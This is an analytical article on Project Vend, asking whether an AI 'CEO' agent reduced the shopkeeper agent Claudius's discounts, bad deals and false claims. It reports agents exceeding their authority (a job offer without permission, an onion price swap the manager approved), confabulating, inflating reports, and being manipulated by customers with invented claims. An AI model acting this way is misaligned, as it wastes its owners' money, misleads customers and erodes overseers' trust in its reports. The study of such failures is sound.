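# The AI manager in Anthropic's Project Vend: did it correct the shopkeeper agent?

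## What was Project Vend, and why was a manager put above the shopkeeper?

Project Vend is an experiment in which AI agents run small shops in real offices. Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, began it in spring 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI safety company that built the shops and does their physical work. At first a single Claude agent, Claudius, dealt with customers, chose the products and set the prices. It lost money, largely because customers talked it into discounts and gifts. Anthropic and Andon Labs then put a second Claude agent above it, a CEO named Seymour Cash, to make sure Claudius made a profit. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so it was unclear whether the manager would stop the shopkeeper's mistakes or approve them and perhaps make them worse.

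Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a test Andon Labs released in February 2025 in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. In *Reality*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said they wanted to try the same thing with real goods. They expected vandals to wreck a machine in a public place, so they asked Anthropic, already a client, for space in its office. They said they reused nearly all of the simulation's code and had a first version within about three days.

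### The shopkeeper as an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to take actions over many steps. Anthropic's video about the shop, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, follows an order for Swedish candy through that loop. An employee writes to Claudius on Slack, the workplace chat service. Claudius searches the web for the candy, emails wholesalers about supply and cost, and quotes a price. If the employee agrees, Claudius places the order, asks Andon Labs to carry the goods to the office, and tells the employee when to collect and pay. At each step, the model produces text, the surrounding software carries out the action, and the result is added to what the model reads next.

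Scaffolding is the engineers' term for everything they build around the model to make this possible: prompts, tools, memory and message channels. The central piece is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on phase one, includes an excerpt from the first system prompt. In it, Claudius owns a vending machine and has the task of making profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it had to pay Andon Labs by the hour for physical labour.

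Memory was a problem from the start. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a shop's full history soon exceeds it. Anthropic therefore gave Claudius tools for keeping notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow. Vending-Bench kept only the most recent text in the window, and the first shop probably did too, since it ran on almost the same code. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) links some of its agents' false statements about special orders to this limit: the correct information no longer fit in the window, or the agent didn't check it with a tool.

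The other recurring problem was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the person or agent it is talking to even when that makes it less accurate or worse at its task. Andon Labs called all of its shop agents very sycophantic and reported that they gave discounts against explicit instructions. In a typical exchange from the first shop, Claudius was offering Anthropic's employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius praised the point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again to customers who asked.

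### Phase one and its losses

The first trial lasted about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Petersson, speaking from memory a year later, said 3.5. It could search the web, take notes, change prices at the checkout, talk to customers on Slack and send email. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

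Backlund and Petersson had expected Claudius to curate snacks by studying which products sold and adjusting the stock. They also wanted it to behave like an entrepreneur, treating a single request for an unusual product as a hint about demand and acting on it if several other people asked too. Instead, employees used the Slack channel to order odd specialities, Claudius tried to get whatever they named, and the shop became more like a personal shopping service.

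Discounts did the most persistent damage. Anthropic reported that customers talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes, then used them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. In the video, an employee recalls persuading Claudius that he was Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a 10% code for his followers. When a customer mentioned the code while buying something expensive, Claudius gave the supposed influencer a free cube, and colleagues soon claimed to be influencers too. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said a member of his team gained $200 by claiming that Claudius had already promised a discount.

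Claudius also mispriced tungsten cubes. An employee had jokingly requested a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and started a fashion for them in the office. Claudius quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost, so it lost money on an item that could have earned a high margin. The steepest fall in the shop's net worth came from a large purchase of metal cubes that it then sold at a loss. Lewis-Kraus, in the New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*, puts the fall at 17% on a single day in April.

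Claudius also confabulated, meaning that it presented false statements as fact without having grounds for them. For a time it told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo. The strangest confabulations began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, although no such person worked there. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another supplier, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what had triggered the episode.

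In its June report, Anthropic guessed that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. The company suggested stronger prompts, structured reflection on business results, better search, software for keeping track of customers and, in the longer run, training that rewards sound business decisions. It did not suggest putting a second agent in charge of the first.

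### What changed in phase two

Anthropic described the later setup in a second report, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). It warned that there is no clean boundary between the phases, because the team kept changing the system. Anthropic switched the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It rewrote Claudius's instructions to address earlier mistakes, but it did not train a model specifically for shopkeeping or add sophisticated new filters against manipulation. Resistance to persuasive customers therefore depended on the model, the instructions, the tools and the new colleagues.

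Several of the tools addressed specific losses from phase one. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for an item, which made Claudius less likely to sell it at a loss by accident. A web browser let Claudius check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. It also received customer-management software, online feedback forms and a way to set itself reminders. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a human had to see each purchase before it went through.

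The business grew at the same time, with a second machine in San Francisco and new shops in New York and London. To handle the traffic, Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches, one for each conversation, each with its own context. Backlund told Latent Space that when ten Slack conversations were open at once, a single agent had to jump between unrelated orders, and customers got poor service. The branches shared some memory, and customers still felt they were dealing with one shopkeeper. Presumably, though, a branch could know about a promise made in another conversation only if the promise had reached the shared memory.

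A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. Anthropic came to regard it as a more successful addition than the manager. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's organisation chart. Seymour Cash is at the top, with Slack channels to Claudius, Clothius and the human staff. Further lines lead to the wholesalers and Andon Labs.

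### The manager's job

Petersson gave the most direct explanation on record for the manager when he told Latent Space that Claudius was not putting the finances first. When somebody asked for a free item, the helpful answer was yes. Andon Labs therefore made another agent to keep an eye on Claudius and prompted it, in his words, "super hard to be super capitalistic", with profit as its priority at all times. The manager's name came from a staff vote that Claudius ran and badly lost control of.

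Anthropic described the purpose somewhat differently, writing that it wanted to put Claudius under more pressure to perform and to stop the indiscriminate discounts and gifts. In the video, Anthropic's staff describe a division of labour in which Claudius talks to employees while Seymour Cash looks after the long-term health of the business. A division of labour can work with two copies of one model, provided that each has its own task and its own information. Checking the shopkeeper's decisions is harder, because the manager has to refuse things that the shopkeeper found reasonable, and here the manager was the same model with a different prompt.

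A finding from Andon Labs gave some reason to hope that a prompt would be enough. An agent facing constant exploitative requests returned to more balanced behavior when somebody reminded it of its profit goal and asked it to consider whether its plan was feasible. Employees and well-meaning customers had been giving those reminders. A manager with no other task could, in principle, give them around the clock.

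Anthropic gave the manager a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a method companies use to pair a general aim with measurable results. With it, the manager could tell Claudius to sell 100 items in a week, for example, or to complete no transaction at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel reserved for the two agents, where they also discussed strategy. Anthropic published one message in which the manager congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, slightly more than double the target, and set out a "Q3 Mission" of $15,000 in revenue, of which the shop had taken $2,649.20 so far.

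The quarterly target was ambitious. By 28 August 2025, the seven machines Andon Labs then had in companies' offices had sold a little over $14,000 of goods in total since the beginning. The manager, whose job was to watch the numbers, also slightly miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when its own two figures leave $12,350.80. The difference was too small to matter to the shop.

The same message contains the two rules that gave the manager its power over prices. All financial decisions required the CEO's approval, and Claudius was to set no price under a 50% margin. In ordinary commercial usage, margin is the share of the selling price that remains after the cost of the goods:

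margin = (price − cost) ÷ price

For an item that costs the shop $10, a 50% margin therefore means a price of at least $20, since (20 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0.5. Adding half the cost instead would give a price of $15 and a margin of only 33%. Any discount on an item priced at $20 would break the rule. Ten per cent off lowers the price to $18 and the margin to 44%, and the old 25% employee discount lowers them to $15 and 33%. If Claudius had followed the rule strictly, it could have discounted only goods priced at more than twice their cost. Refunds and store credits do not change the listed price, so the margin rule did not cover them and only the approval rule restricted them.

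Lenient requests, in which Claudius asked to give a customer a discount, refund or credit, thus went to the manager for a decision. Backlund told Latent Space that the manager would insist on the margins, Claudius would answer that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, and the two would talk it over. Graham likewise told CBS News that the agents negotiate and eventually settle on a price to offer the employee. This is a looser relationship than "approval" suggests, and it left Claudius, which customers had been pressing, to present the customer's case. Anthropic has not said how much of the original conversation the manager could read before it decided.

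The shop always had safeguards beyond the manager. Humans reviewed purchase requests, and Andon Labs required a person to complete the final step of any order. Andon Labs also ran separate oversight agents, which read overlapping stretches of the shop agents' messages and reported signs of harmful or unintended behaviour to its staff. Unlike Seymour Cash, the manager, which worked inside the business and talked with Claudius daily, these agents were outside the business and took no part in its decisions.

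### Dates and missing records

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Andon Labs releases the simulated Vending-Bench |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's chart of weekly profits begins, as The Decoder describes it |
| 31 March to 1 April | Claudius invents a colleague and claims to be a person |
| April | The sale of tungsten cubes cuts the shop's net worth by 17% in a day |
| 27 June | Anthropic reports on phase one and mentions that Andon Labs has since improved the scaffolding |
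| July to September | The quarter named in the manager's "Q3 Mission" message, if it follows the calendar year |
| 28 August | Andon Labs describes a CEO agent above two operations agents, together "for months" |
| Mid-November | The Wall Street Journal agrees to a trial in its newsroom, which runs first without the manager and then with it |
| 18 December | Anthropic reports on phase two |

Anthropic's written account does not give the day the manager started. The August safety report does not name the deployment it describes, but the CEO agent there also favored the word "empire", which Seymour Cash used in the message about the third quarter. If it was the same agent, the manager was probably at work by early summer, under Sonnet 4.0, long before the shop became steadily profitable in October. The order of events is clearer in the newsroom trial, though the model changed there at the same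 time as the manager arrived. According to Joanna Stern's article for the Journal, republished by To Vima, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 for a week without a manager, and then a version on Sonnet 4.5 was introduced together with Seymour Cash.

The manager's full prompt is unpublished, and the best available substitute is Petersson's brief description, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the approval rule and the 50% floor were in the manager's instructions or whether the manager came up with them itself. It is also unclear whether software blocked sales that broke these rules or whether the rules were only messages in a chat channel. The complete logs are unpublished too. Anthropic has released a few messages and some totals, and Andon Labs has released anonymised excerpts, some of which it shortened for clarity. Both chose striking or funny examples, so they are unlikely to have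 included routine refusals, in which the manager said no and Claudius passed the answer on.

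## Did the manager reduce discounts and giveaways?

According to some totals released by Anthropic, Claudius gave far fewer discounts and fewer free items after the manager arrived, but customers received more refunds and store credits. The manager also approved most of the lenient requests that Claudius brought to it. The totals are counts without dollar amounts, so they don't show whether the shop gave away less money overall. They also don't show how much of the change was due to the manager.

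### The published figures

According to Anthropic, the number of discounts fell by about 80% after it introduced the manager, and the number of items given away fell by half. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager denied over 100 lenient requests and approved about eight for every one it denied.

The approval rate follows from that ratio:

approved ÷ (approved + denied) = 8 ÷ (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

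"About eight" is rounded, but any ratio between 7.5 and 8.5 gives an approval rate between 88% and 89.5%. If the manager denied more than 100 requests, it approved more than 800 and decided more than 900. Anthropic does not give the dates for this count. If it ran from the start of July to the report in mid-December, the manager decided a little over five requests a day, so it was in regular use.

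The four kinds of generosity cost the shop different amounts. With a discount, the shop still receives part of the price. A refund returns what the customer paid, and a store credit lets the customer take goods later without paying for them. Anthropic wrote that refunds and credits meant "entirely forgone revenue" and that the manager had allowed them in place of discounts. The manager's own margin rule did not prevent refunds or credits.

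### How the shop could stay just as generous

The reported changes could leave the total unchanged. Suppose that before the manager arrived, the shop gave 100 discounts of $5, 20 free items priced at $20, ten refunds of $20 and ten store credits of $20. These numbers are invented, but the percentages applied to them come from Anthropic.

| Invented example | Before | Reported change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
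| Discounts of $5 | 100, costing $500 | down 80% | 20, costing $100 |
| Free items at $20 | 20, costing $400 | down by half | 10, costing $200 |
| Refunds of $20 | 10, costing $200 | tripled | 30, costing $600 |
| Store credits of $20 | 10, costing $200 | doubled | 20, costing $400 |
| Total | 140 concessions, $1,300 | | 80 concessions, $1,300 |

The number of concessions falls by more than 40%, and the shop still gives up $1,300 in revenue.

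The result depends on the starting mix. Let D, G, R and C stand for the dollars the shop lost to discounts, gifts, refunds and credits before the manager came. If the average size of each concession stays the same, then

total after = 0.2D + 0.5G + 3R + 2C

and the total falls only if 0.8D + 0.5G is larger than 2R + C. In the example both sides equal $600. With two refunds and two credits at the start instead of ten of each, the total would drop from $980 to $500, and the manager would look like a success. With twenty of each, it would rise from $1,700 to $2,300. Anthropic has not published the starting numbers, so any of these outcomes fits its report.

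The example counts lost revenue, as Anthropic did, and the lost profit would be somewhat different. A $20 credit spent on goods that cost the shop $10 loses the shop $10 if the customer would not otherwise have bought anything, and an unused credit costs nothing. A refund costs the full $20 if the customer keeps the goods, but if the shop never ordered them, the refund only cancels a sale that would not have happened anyway.

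### What the counts leave out

Anthropic's figures are total counts from a period when the business was growing, so the manager's record could look considerably better per sale. If the number of sales doubled, discounts per sale fell by 90% and free items per sale by 75%, while credits per sale stayed level and refunds per sale rose by half. If sales tripled, even the refund rate was flat. Anthropic also does not say which weeks it used as the "before" period. If they included the first month, when employees were competing to get discount codes out of Claudius, some of the 80% drop in discounts would have happened anyway as the fad passed.

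Some of the refunds were probably owed. A customer who pays for a special order that never arrives should get the money back, and a manager should approve that refund. Phase two made such cases more likely because the new payment links let Claudius collect money before it ordered anything. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs mentions customers asking for refunds in a shop that had a CEO agent, at a time when Andon Labs staff, who handled refunds by hand, were slow to respond. Andon Labs does not say why the customers wanted their money back. Anthropic's totals do not separate refunds for failed orders from refunds granted only because the customer was persuasive.

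A count of concessions also gives small and ruinous ones equal weight. Andon Labs describes an agent on Claude Sonnet 4 that ran a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and moments later let him pay the $1,000 with the credit itself. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000. The agent later cancelled orders from the Happy Hour, after somebody questioned whether the shop could afford it. Andon Labs does not say whether this agent had a manager. A tally of store credits could record this as one credit or as a thousand, and either way would omit that the agent had promised more than three times what all seven machines had sold by then.

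Price concessions can also go uncounted. If Claudius quotes a customer $20 and then takes off $4, that counts as a discount, but if the two agents agree on $16 before quoting the customer a price, the customer pays the same and no discount appears. Logan Graham's description of the agents negotiating a price to offer the employee suggests that some concessions were made this way, though nobody has said how many.

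The 89% approval rate also needs careful reading, because it covers only the requests that Claudius chose to send to the manager. A high rate would be reasonable if Claudius rejected absurd requests itself and forwarded only those from customers with a real grievance. If it forwarded whatever a persistent customer wanted, the same rate would mean that the manager was approving Claudius's mistakes. Claudius may also have granted some concessions without asking the manager. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the requests by type or merit, or explained how it counted requests that the manager reduced before approving or that Claudius resubmitted after a refusal.

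The number of denials may, however, understate the manager's influence. Because Claudius had to ask permission for every discount, it may have stopped proposing the weaker ones, which would then never be counted as denials. Denials alone seem too few to explain the 80% fall in discounts, unless discounts were rare to begin with. If all of the roughly 100 denials concerned discounts and they caused the whole fall, the shop would have been giving only about 125 discounts over a comparable period before. If it had been giving 500, then 400 disappeared, and denials could explain only a quarter of them. The rest may have disappeared because of the approval rule, because of Claudius's new instructions, or because customers stopped asking.

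Anthropic had no comparison group that could separate these possibilities. It did not keep one shop without a manager while the others had one, and it did not switch the manager on and off in alternate weeks, which would have been easy and would have shown whether discounts returned when the manager was off. The newsroom trial cannot isolate the manager's effect either, because the model changed at the same time.

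### Did the manager make the shop profitable?

A shop can become profitable without giving away any less. To continue the invented example, suppose the shop sells goods listed at $2,000 that cost it $1,000, and gives up $1,300 in concessions. It takes in $700 and loses $300. If it then sells twice as much at the same list prices and unit costs and still gives up $1,300, it takes in $2,700 against costs of $2,000 and earns $700. This could happen even if the manager had no effect on the total given away.

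Anthropic's own accounts differ on how much credit the new hierarchy deserves. In the video that Learning Library transcribed, staff say the business stabilised after they divided the labour among new agents and changed the underlying architecture. They say these changes seem to have reduced some of the losses, so that the shop made "a modest amount of money" in the later part of the experiment. This cautious statement is the most favourable from anyone inside the project, and in it the staff credit all the new agents and the architecture together. One speaker adds that having Claude as both CEO and store manager was perhaps "just too similar".

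On *60 Minutes*, CBS News presented the AI CEO as the solution that Anthropic and Andon Labs had found for the scams and losses, but gave no figures on what it had achieved. When the interviewer asked how well Claudius was running the business, Graham answered that it had lost quite a bit of money. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025), a Fortune article about the programme's interview with Anthropic's chief executive, dates the broadcast to November 2025, a month before Anthropic published its totals.

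Some later write-ups did have the figures and still favoured the manager. Blockworks' newsletter article *The theory and practice of AI companies* concludes that the manager's targets and guidance helped, since Claudius gave away less and the business eventually made a profit, though perhaps only because customers had grown tired of asking. Enterprise DNA, a training company, made the strongest claim, calling the CEO layer the change that "made the biggest difference" and describing the result as immediate, citing the drop in discounts and giveaways. That drop is only half of Anthropic's result, and reporting it alone would make almost any manager look effective.

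Anthropic's written report reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the shop may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it", and that pressure from above was not much help and might have been a hindrance. Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, told Latent Space that the manager had not worked as well as they had hoped, because it was strict at first and then began to allow exceptions.

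The dates are evidence against an immediate effect. The Decoder describes a chart with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits only from October. The manager had probably been at work since early summer, but at the end of August Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson as saying that the shop was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". That timing points to the autumn, which fits the October date, but Petersson did not credit the manager for the shop's success.

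Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, just before the steady profits began. It has not said what day the shop switched to the new model, so the timing at most suggests that the new model helped. The manager may still have helped shrink the losses over the summer, which would fit the video, but it is very unlikely to have made the shop profitable by itself.

### What else changed in the same months

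Anthropic and Andon Labs made so many changes to the shop that almost any one of them could explain the profits. Several would also have reduced discounts or gifts even without a manager.

| Change | Possible effect without a manager |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replace Sonnet 3.7 | Better pricing, more resistance to tricks |
| New and later firmer prompts for Claudius | Fewer unwise discounts |
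| Claudius always sees what an item cost | Fewer accidental sales at a loss |
| Claudius must research price and delivery before quoting | Higher and more realistic prices |
| Payment links | Fewer unpaid orders, but more occasions for refunds |
| Customer-management software | Better records of orders and promises |
| A separate branch of Claudius for each conversation | Less confusion between orders |
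| Clothius sells custom merchandise | New products, many with decent margins |
| Andon Labs buys a laser etching machine | Profit on some kinds of tungsten cube |
| New machines in San Francisco, New York and London | More sales |
| Customers tire of asking for deals | Fewer requests for discounts and gifts |

Better prompts are the most direct alternative explanation for the fall in discounts. Anthropic wrote that they helped it get around Claudius's tendency to give unwise discounts, which is the same improvement that the 80% figure measures. It did not say how much of the fall came from the prompts. Their effect is also hard to separate from the manager's in principle, because the manager acted on Claudius by sending it text. A message from the manager that forbids prices under a 50% margin works much like another line in Claudius's instructions, and Anthropic might have got the same effect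 by writing the rule there itself.

Higher prices would have raised profits even if Claudius had remained as generous. Anthropic found that prices tended to rise once Claudius had to check its figures before quoting, and customers noticed. In one Slack message that Graham showed CBS News, an employee asked why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish. The manager's margin rule also favored higher prices, so it may have contributed, but Anthropic attributed the improvement to the procedures and the research tools.

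Merchandise was a new source of revenue that the shop did not have in the first month. The Decoder reports a margin of more than 40% on Clothius's best seller, a branded stress ball, and a 50% loss on each branded hat. Both fall short of the manager's 50% minimum margin, but nobody has said whether that minimum applied to merchandise. The manager was also above Clothius in the organisation chart, but its published message about margins was addressed to Claudius.

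The profit chart cannot separate these causes because it combines all locations. The new shops opened at different times, and separate figures might have shown, for example, whether New York and London were profitable from the start, with customers who had not spent months learning how to get free things out of Claudius. Those figures would not have isolated the manager's effect, but they would have separated the effect of a better system from the effect of customers losing interest.

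That last effect may have been large. Most of the people who had been talking Claudius into discounts were Anthropic employees doing it for fun, and Anthropic noticed that they had begun to tire of it and had largely moved on to other tricks. The fading novelty was one reason Anthropic took the shop to the Wall Street Journal, where the customers were new to it. Fewer requests would lead to fewer discounts even without a manager. But the manager could have caused some of the fatigue. Asking for deals is less fun when Claudius has to check with its manager and sometimes comes back with a refusal, and employees who were refused may not have tried again. Anthropic published no count of customers' requests before and after the manager arrived, so it is unclear how much of the drop in discounts came from stricter management and how much from customers losing interest.

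## Did the manager stop bad deals?

Anthropic has published one detailed case of the manager reviewing a bad deal, a contract on the price of onions. The manager approved it and wrote out the terms, but a human employee stopped it. In another case, Claudius began hiring a security officer and mentioned the manager only after a colleague had objected, so the manager may never have heard of the plan. Both cases come from a list of things that went wrong, so they don't show how many bad deals the manager turned down.

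### The onion contract

A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. According to Anthropic, neither Claudius nor the manager saw a problem. The manager itself replied to the engineer, praising the "innovative contract approach" and calling the price lock brilliant. It listed two wholesalers, one that charged between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound in bulk and another that gave prices only on request. The manager offered to lock in the middle of the first wholesaler's range, $0.65 a pound, for 400 pounds, or $260 in total.

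Under these terms the shop would not sell the engineer any onions. The engineer would buy them directly in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference from $0.65 in cash. If onions cost more than that, the shop would pay the engineer, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop:

shop's gain = 400 × ($0.65 − January price per pound)

| January price per pound | Engineer pays the supplier | Cash settlement | Engineer's total cost | Shop's result |
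|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays the shop $60 | $260 | +$60 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 | $0 |
| $0.90 | $360 | Shop pays the engineer $100 | $260 | −$100 |
| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays the engineer $260 | $260 | −$260 |

The engineer would pay $260 whatever the onions cost, so the shop took on all the price risk. The shop could gain at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no upper limit.

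The manager asked for no fee in return. Contracts that fix a price in advance often have no fee, because both sides have a reason to want them. A farmer who agrees to sell at $0.65 gives up the chance of a higher price but no longer has to worry about a lower one. The shop had no onions whose value it needed to protect, so the contract was only a bet that onions would get cheaper. If the January price was equally likely to land anywhere in the wholesaler's range, the bet would have earned nothing on average, which makes it a strange deal for an agent whose prompt put profit first.

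An ordinary sale under the manager's margin rule would have been much safer. If onions cost $0.65 a pound, a 50% margin means a price of $1.30, or $520 for the whole order. If the shop had locked in that price and bought the onions itself in January, it would still have made $160 with onions at $0.90, and it would have lost money only if they rose above $1.30. The engineer might well have refused to pay twice the wholesale price, but then the shop would have lost nothing. The margin rule couldn't apply to the contract the manager wrote, because the shop sold nothing under it and so had no selling price.

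The terms were also loose for a shop whose customers enjoyed exploiting it. The manager did not define the "actual price", so the engineer could have bought fancy onions at $3 a pound and billed the shop for the $940 difference. It also didn't ask for a deposit in case the price fell and the engineer didn't pay. The final version might have been tighter than this draft, but the only next step the manager listed was to get exact quotes from both suppliers, which would have made the locked price more precise without reducing the shop's risk.

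It is hard to tell how much of the scheme was the manager's own idea. The engineer's request, as Anthropic quotes it, could describe an ordinary advance order for onions to be delivered in January. The engineer or Claudius may have suggested the cash settlement before the manager wrote its message. If neither did, the manager turned a simple order into a bet. Either way, the manager did more than approve the mistake. It put figures on the contract and added that the arrangement "could work for other bulk sourcing", which would have repeated the mistake on a larger scale.

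The amounts were small. A $100 loss would have been about a quarter of the $408.75 in revenue from a day the manager had once praised as excellent. But the loss grows in proportion to the quantity, so the same contract for 4,000 pounds would have lost $1,000 at the same January price.

### Was the contract illegal?

Another employee told the agents that the contract would violate the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. The manager then cancelled the plan, apologised for "the initial overreach" and said it would stick to legal bulk sourcing.

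The Onion Futures Act probably did not apply. Anthropic wrote that the Act "very specifically bans contracts of this nature", and The Decoder described it more broadly, as a ban on speculating on the future price of onions. The U.S. Code prohibits only contracts for the sale of onions for future delivery "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade" in the United States. A violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000.

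The Onion Futures Act takes its definitions from the Commodity Exchange Act, the main federal law on futures trading, which defines a board of trade as an organised exchange or other trading facility. A trading facility is a system in which several participants can trade by accepting bids or offers open to more than one of them, or through automatic matching. The definition excludes electronic systems that only let two parties negotiate with each other by exchanging messages, which fairly describes an engineer negotiating with a shop on Slack. On this wording, the Onion Futures Act very probably did not cover the contract.

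An ordinary advance order would have been even less likely to fall under the ban, because the same definitions exclude from "future delivery" any sale of a physical commodity that the seller will ship later. The manager's version better fits the law's definition of a "swap", which includes agreements to exchange payments based on the value of commodities or other property. Such an agreement transfers the risk of a price change without transferring ownership of the goods. Swaps have their own rules, which may or may not have allowed this one. The employee may have named the wrong law but been right that the contract was legally risky.

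The employee's objection stopped a bad deal but left the commercial mistake uncorrected. In the reply that Anthropic published, the manager mentioned legality and regulatory risk, but not the unlimited price risk that the shop would have taken on without charging for it. If the engineer had asked for potatoes instead, the Onion Futures Act would not have applied, and nothing in the reply suggests that the manager would have refused.

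The reply also shows no sign that the manager checked the law before giving in. It went along with one employee's confident proposal, then with another's confident objection. Cancelling was the safer choice, since it cost the shop nothing. But a manager that drops a plan whenever somebody cites a law would also drop a good plan when the citation is wrong.

Spotting the legal issue required knowledge of an obscure statute, though Claude had probably seen it in training because the Act is a popular curiosity. Anyone who considered a rise in onion prices could have seen the commercial problem, because the manager had written terms that made the shop pay the difference.

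### The shoplifters and the security officer

The second case began when a member of Anthropic's Education team claimed to have seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, but it didn't know who they were and had no way of finding out. It would have been more useful to start by comparing the stock with the recorded sales, which could have shown whether anything was missing.

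Claudius then asked the employee who had reported the thefts to act as the shop's security officer and began negotiating pay, offering $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off and answered, "This would need CEO approval anyway…"

The manager appears in this case only in that remark. Anthropic does not report that Claudius asked the manager about the wage, before or after the objection, or that the manager knew about the thefts. The manager's published rule required its approval for all financial decisions, which would include setting a wage. Claudius's "anyway" suggests that it knew of such a rule, but it had already proposed a wage to someone who might have accepted it.

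Claudius may have intended to discuss terms first and then ask the manager, as a human shop assistant might, in which case the manager could still have refused the hire. But its remark about approval is weak evidence that it had planned to ask, because it made the remark only when it needed a way out of the conversation. If the employee had accepted $10 an hour and nobody else had been reading, the manager could have stopped the hire only by withdrawing an offer the shop had already made, and only if Claudius had told it about the offer.

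### Who caught the mistakes?

Anthropic also mentions that employees tried to buy gold bars below market value. They could have resold the gold at the market price for a guaranteed profit. Anthropic does not report whether anyone succeeded or whether the manager was involved, so the attempts don't show whether the manager stopped bad deals.

Andon Labs has described further bad deals by shop agents, without naming the offices or showing a manager at work. During the $1 "Happy Hour" that produced $50,000 of store credit, the agent also sold a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar and three tungsten cubes for a dollar each. It reported the problem to Andon Labs only after somebody questioned the sale's finances. It said the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40, and asked whether it should revise some of them. The agent could evidently compare costs with revenue, but it needed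 somebody to prompt it to act on the result.

In another case, a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer blocked it. The agent signed as "Operations Agent", and Andon Labs uses a similar term for the agents that worked under its CEO agent. This shop may therefore have had a manager too, but Andon Labs does not mention one in connection with the email.

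| Case | Who proposed it | Who reviewed it | Who caught it | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion contract | The engineer asked, and the manager set the terms | The manager, which approved | Another employee, on legal grounds | An obscure law, or the effect of a price rise |
| Demanding payment from thieves | Claudius | Nobody on record | Nobody on record | That the thieves were unknown |
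| Security job at $10 an hour | Claudius | Nobody on record | Another employee | Claudius's authority and the minimum wage |
| Gold below market value | Employees | Unreported | Unreported | The market price of gold |
| $1 Cybertruck | A customer asked, and the agent agreed | Nobody on record | Somebody who questioned the finances | What a car costs |
| Email to the university | A customer asked, and the agent drafted it | A human | The same human | What a vending business is for |

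In every case where the outcome is known, a person caught the mistake, usually with ordinary knowledge. The manager could have known nearly all of it, so it did not lack expertise in most of these areas. But there is proof only in the onion case that it had the relevant facts and still went ahead.

The employees who objected were able to because they saw the conversations on the company's Slack. If a customer had made the same arrangement in private, only the agents and any later checks by Andon Labs could have stopped it. A human saw each purchase before it went through, but the onion contract did not require the shop to buy anything. That check might not have happened until January, when the shop already owed money.

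A refusal from the manager would probably have stopped the onion deal without help from a second employee. Over several months in the shop with a CEO agent, Andon Labs saw no operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the CEO's decisions. If Claudius behaved the same way, the onion contract got as far as it did because the manager supported it.

We can't tell much from these few cases about how often the manager failed. Anthropic chose the onion and shoplifting stories for a section titled "What went wrong" and added that there were many others like them. Some of the requests for leniency that the manager denied may have been for deals as bad as the onion contract. A random sample of the proposals it received, with its answers, would be much better evidence of its judgement than a few selected failures.

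Stern reported that in the newsroom trial, outside Anthropic, Claudius rejected price cuts and special orders for a time after the manager arrived, until a reporter produced forged documents. The newer model may partly explain those refusals.

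## Did the manager correct false claims or add to them?

No published exchange shows the manager correcting a false statement by Claudius. The exchanges that Anthropic and Andon Labs have released mostly show exaggeration. In one, a CEO agent repeated a subordinate's sales forecast and made it sound more certain. In others, the agents described small events in increasingly grand language. No published exchange shows the manager repeating a fact that Claudius had plainly invented, so much less is known about how it handled confabulation.

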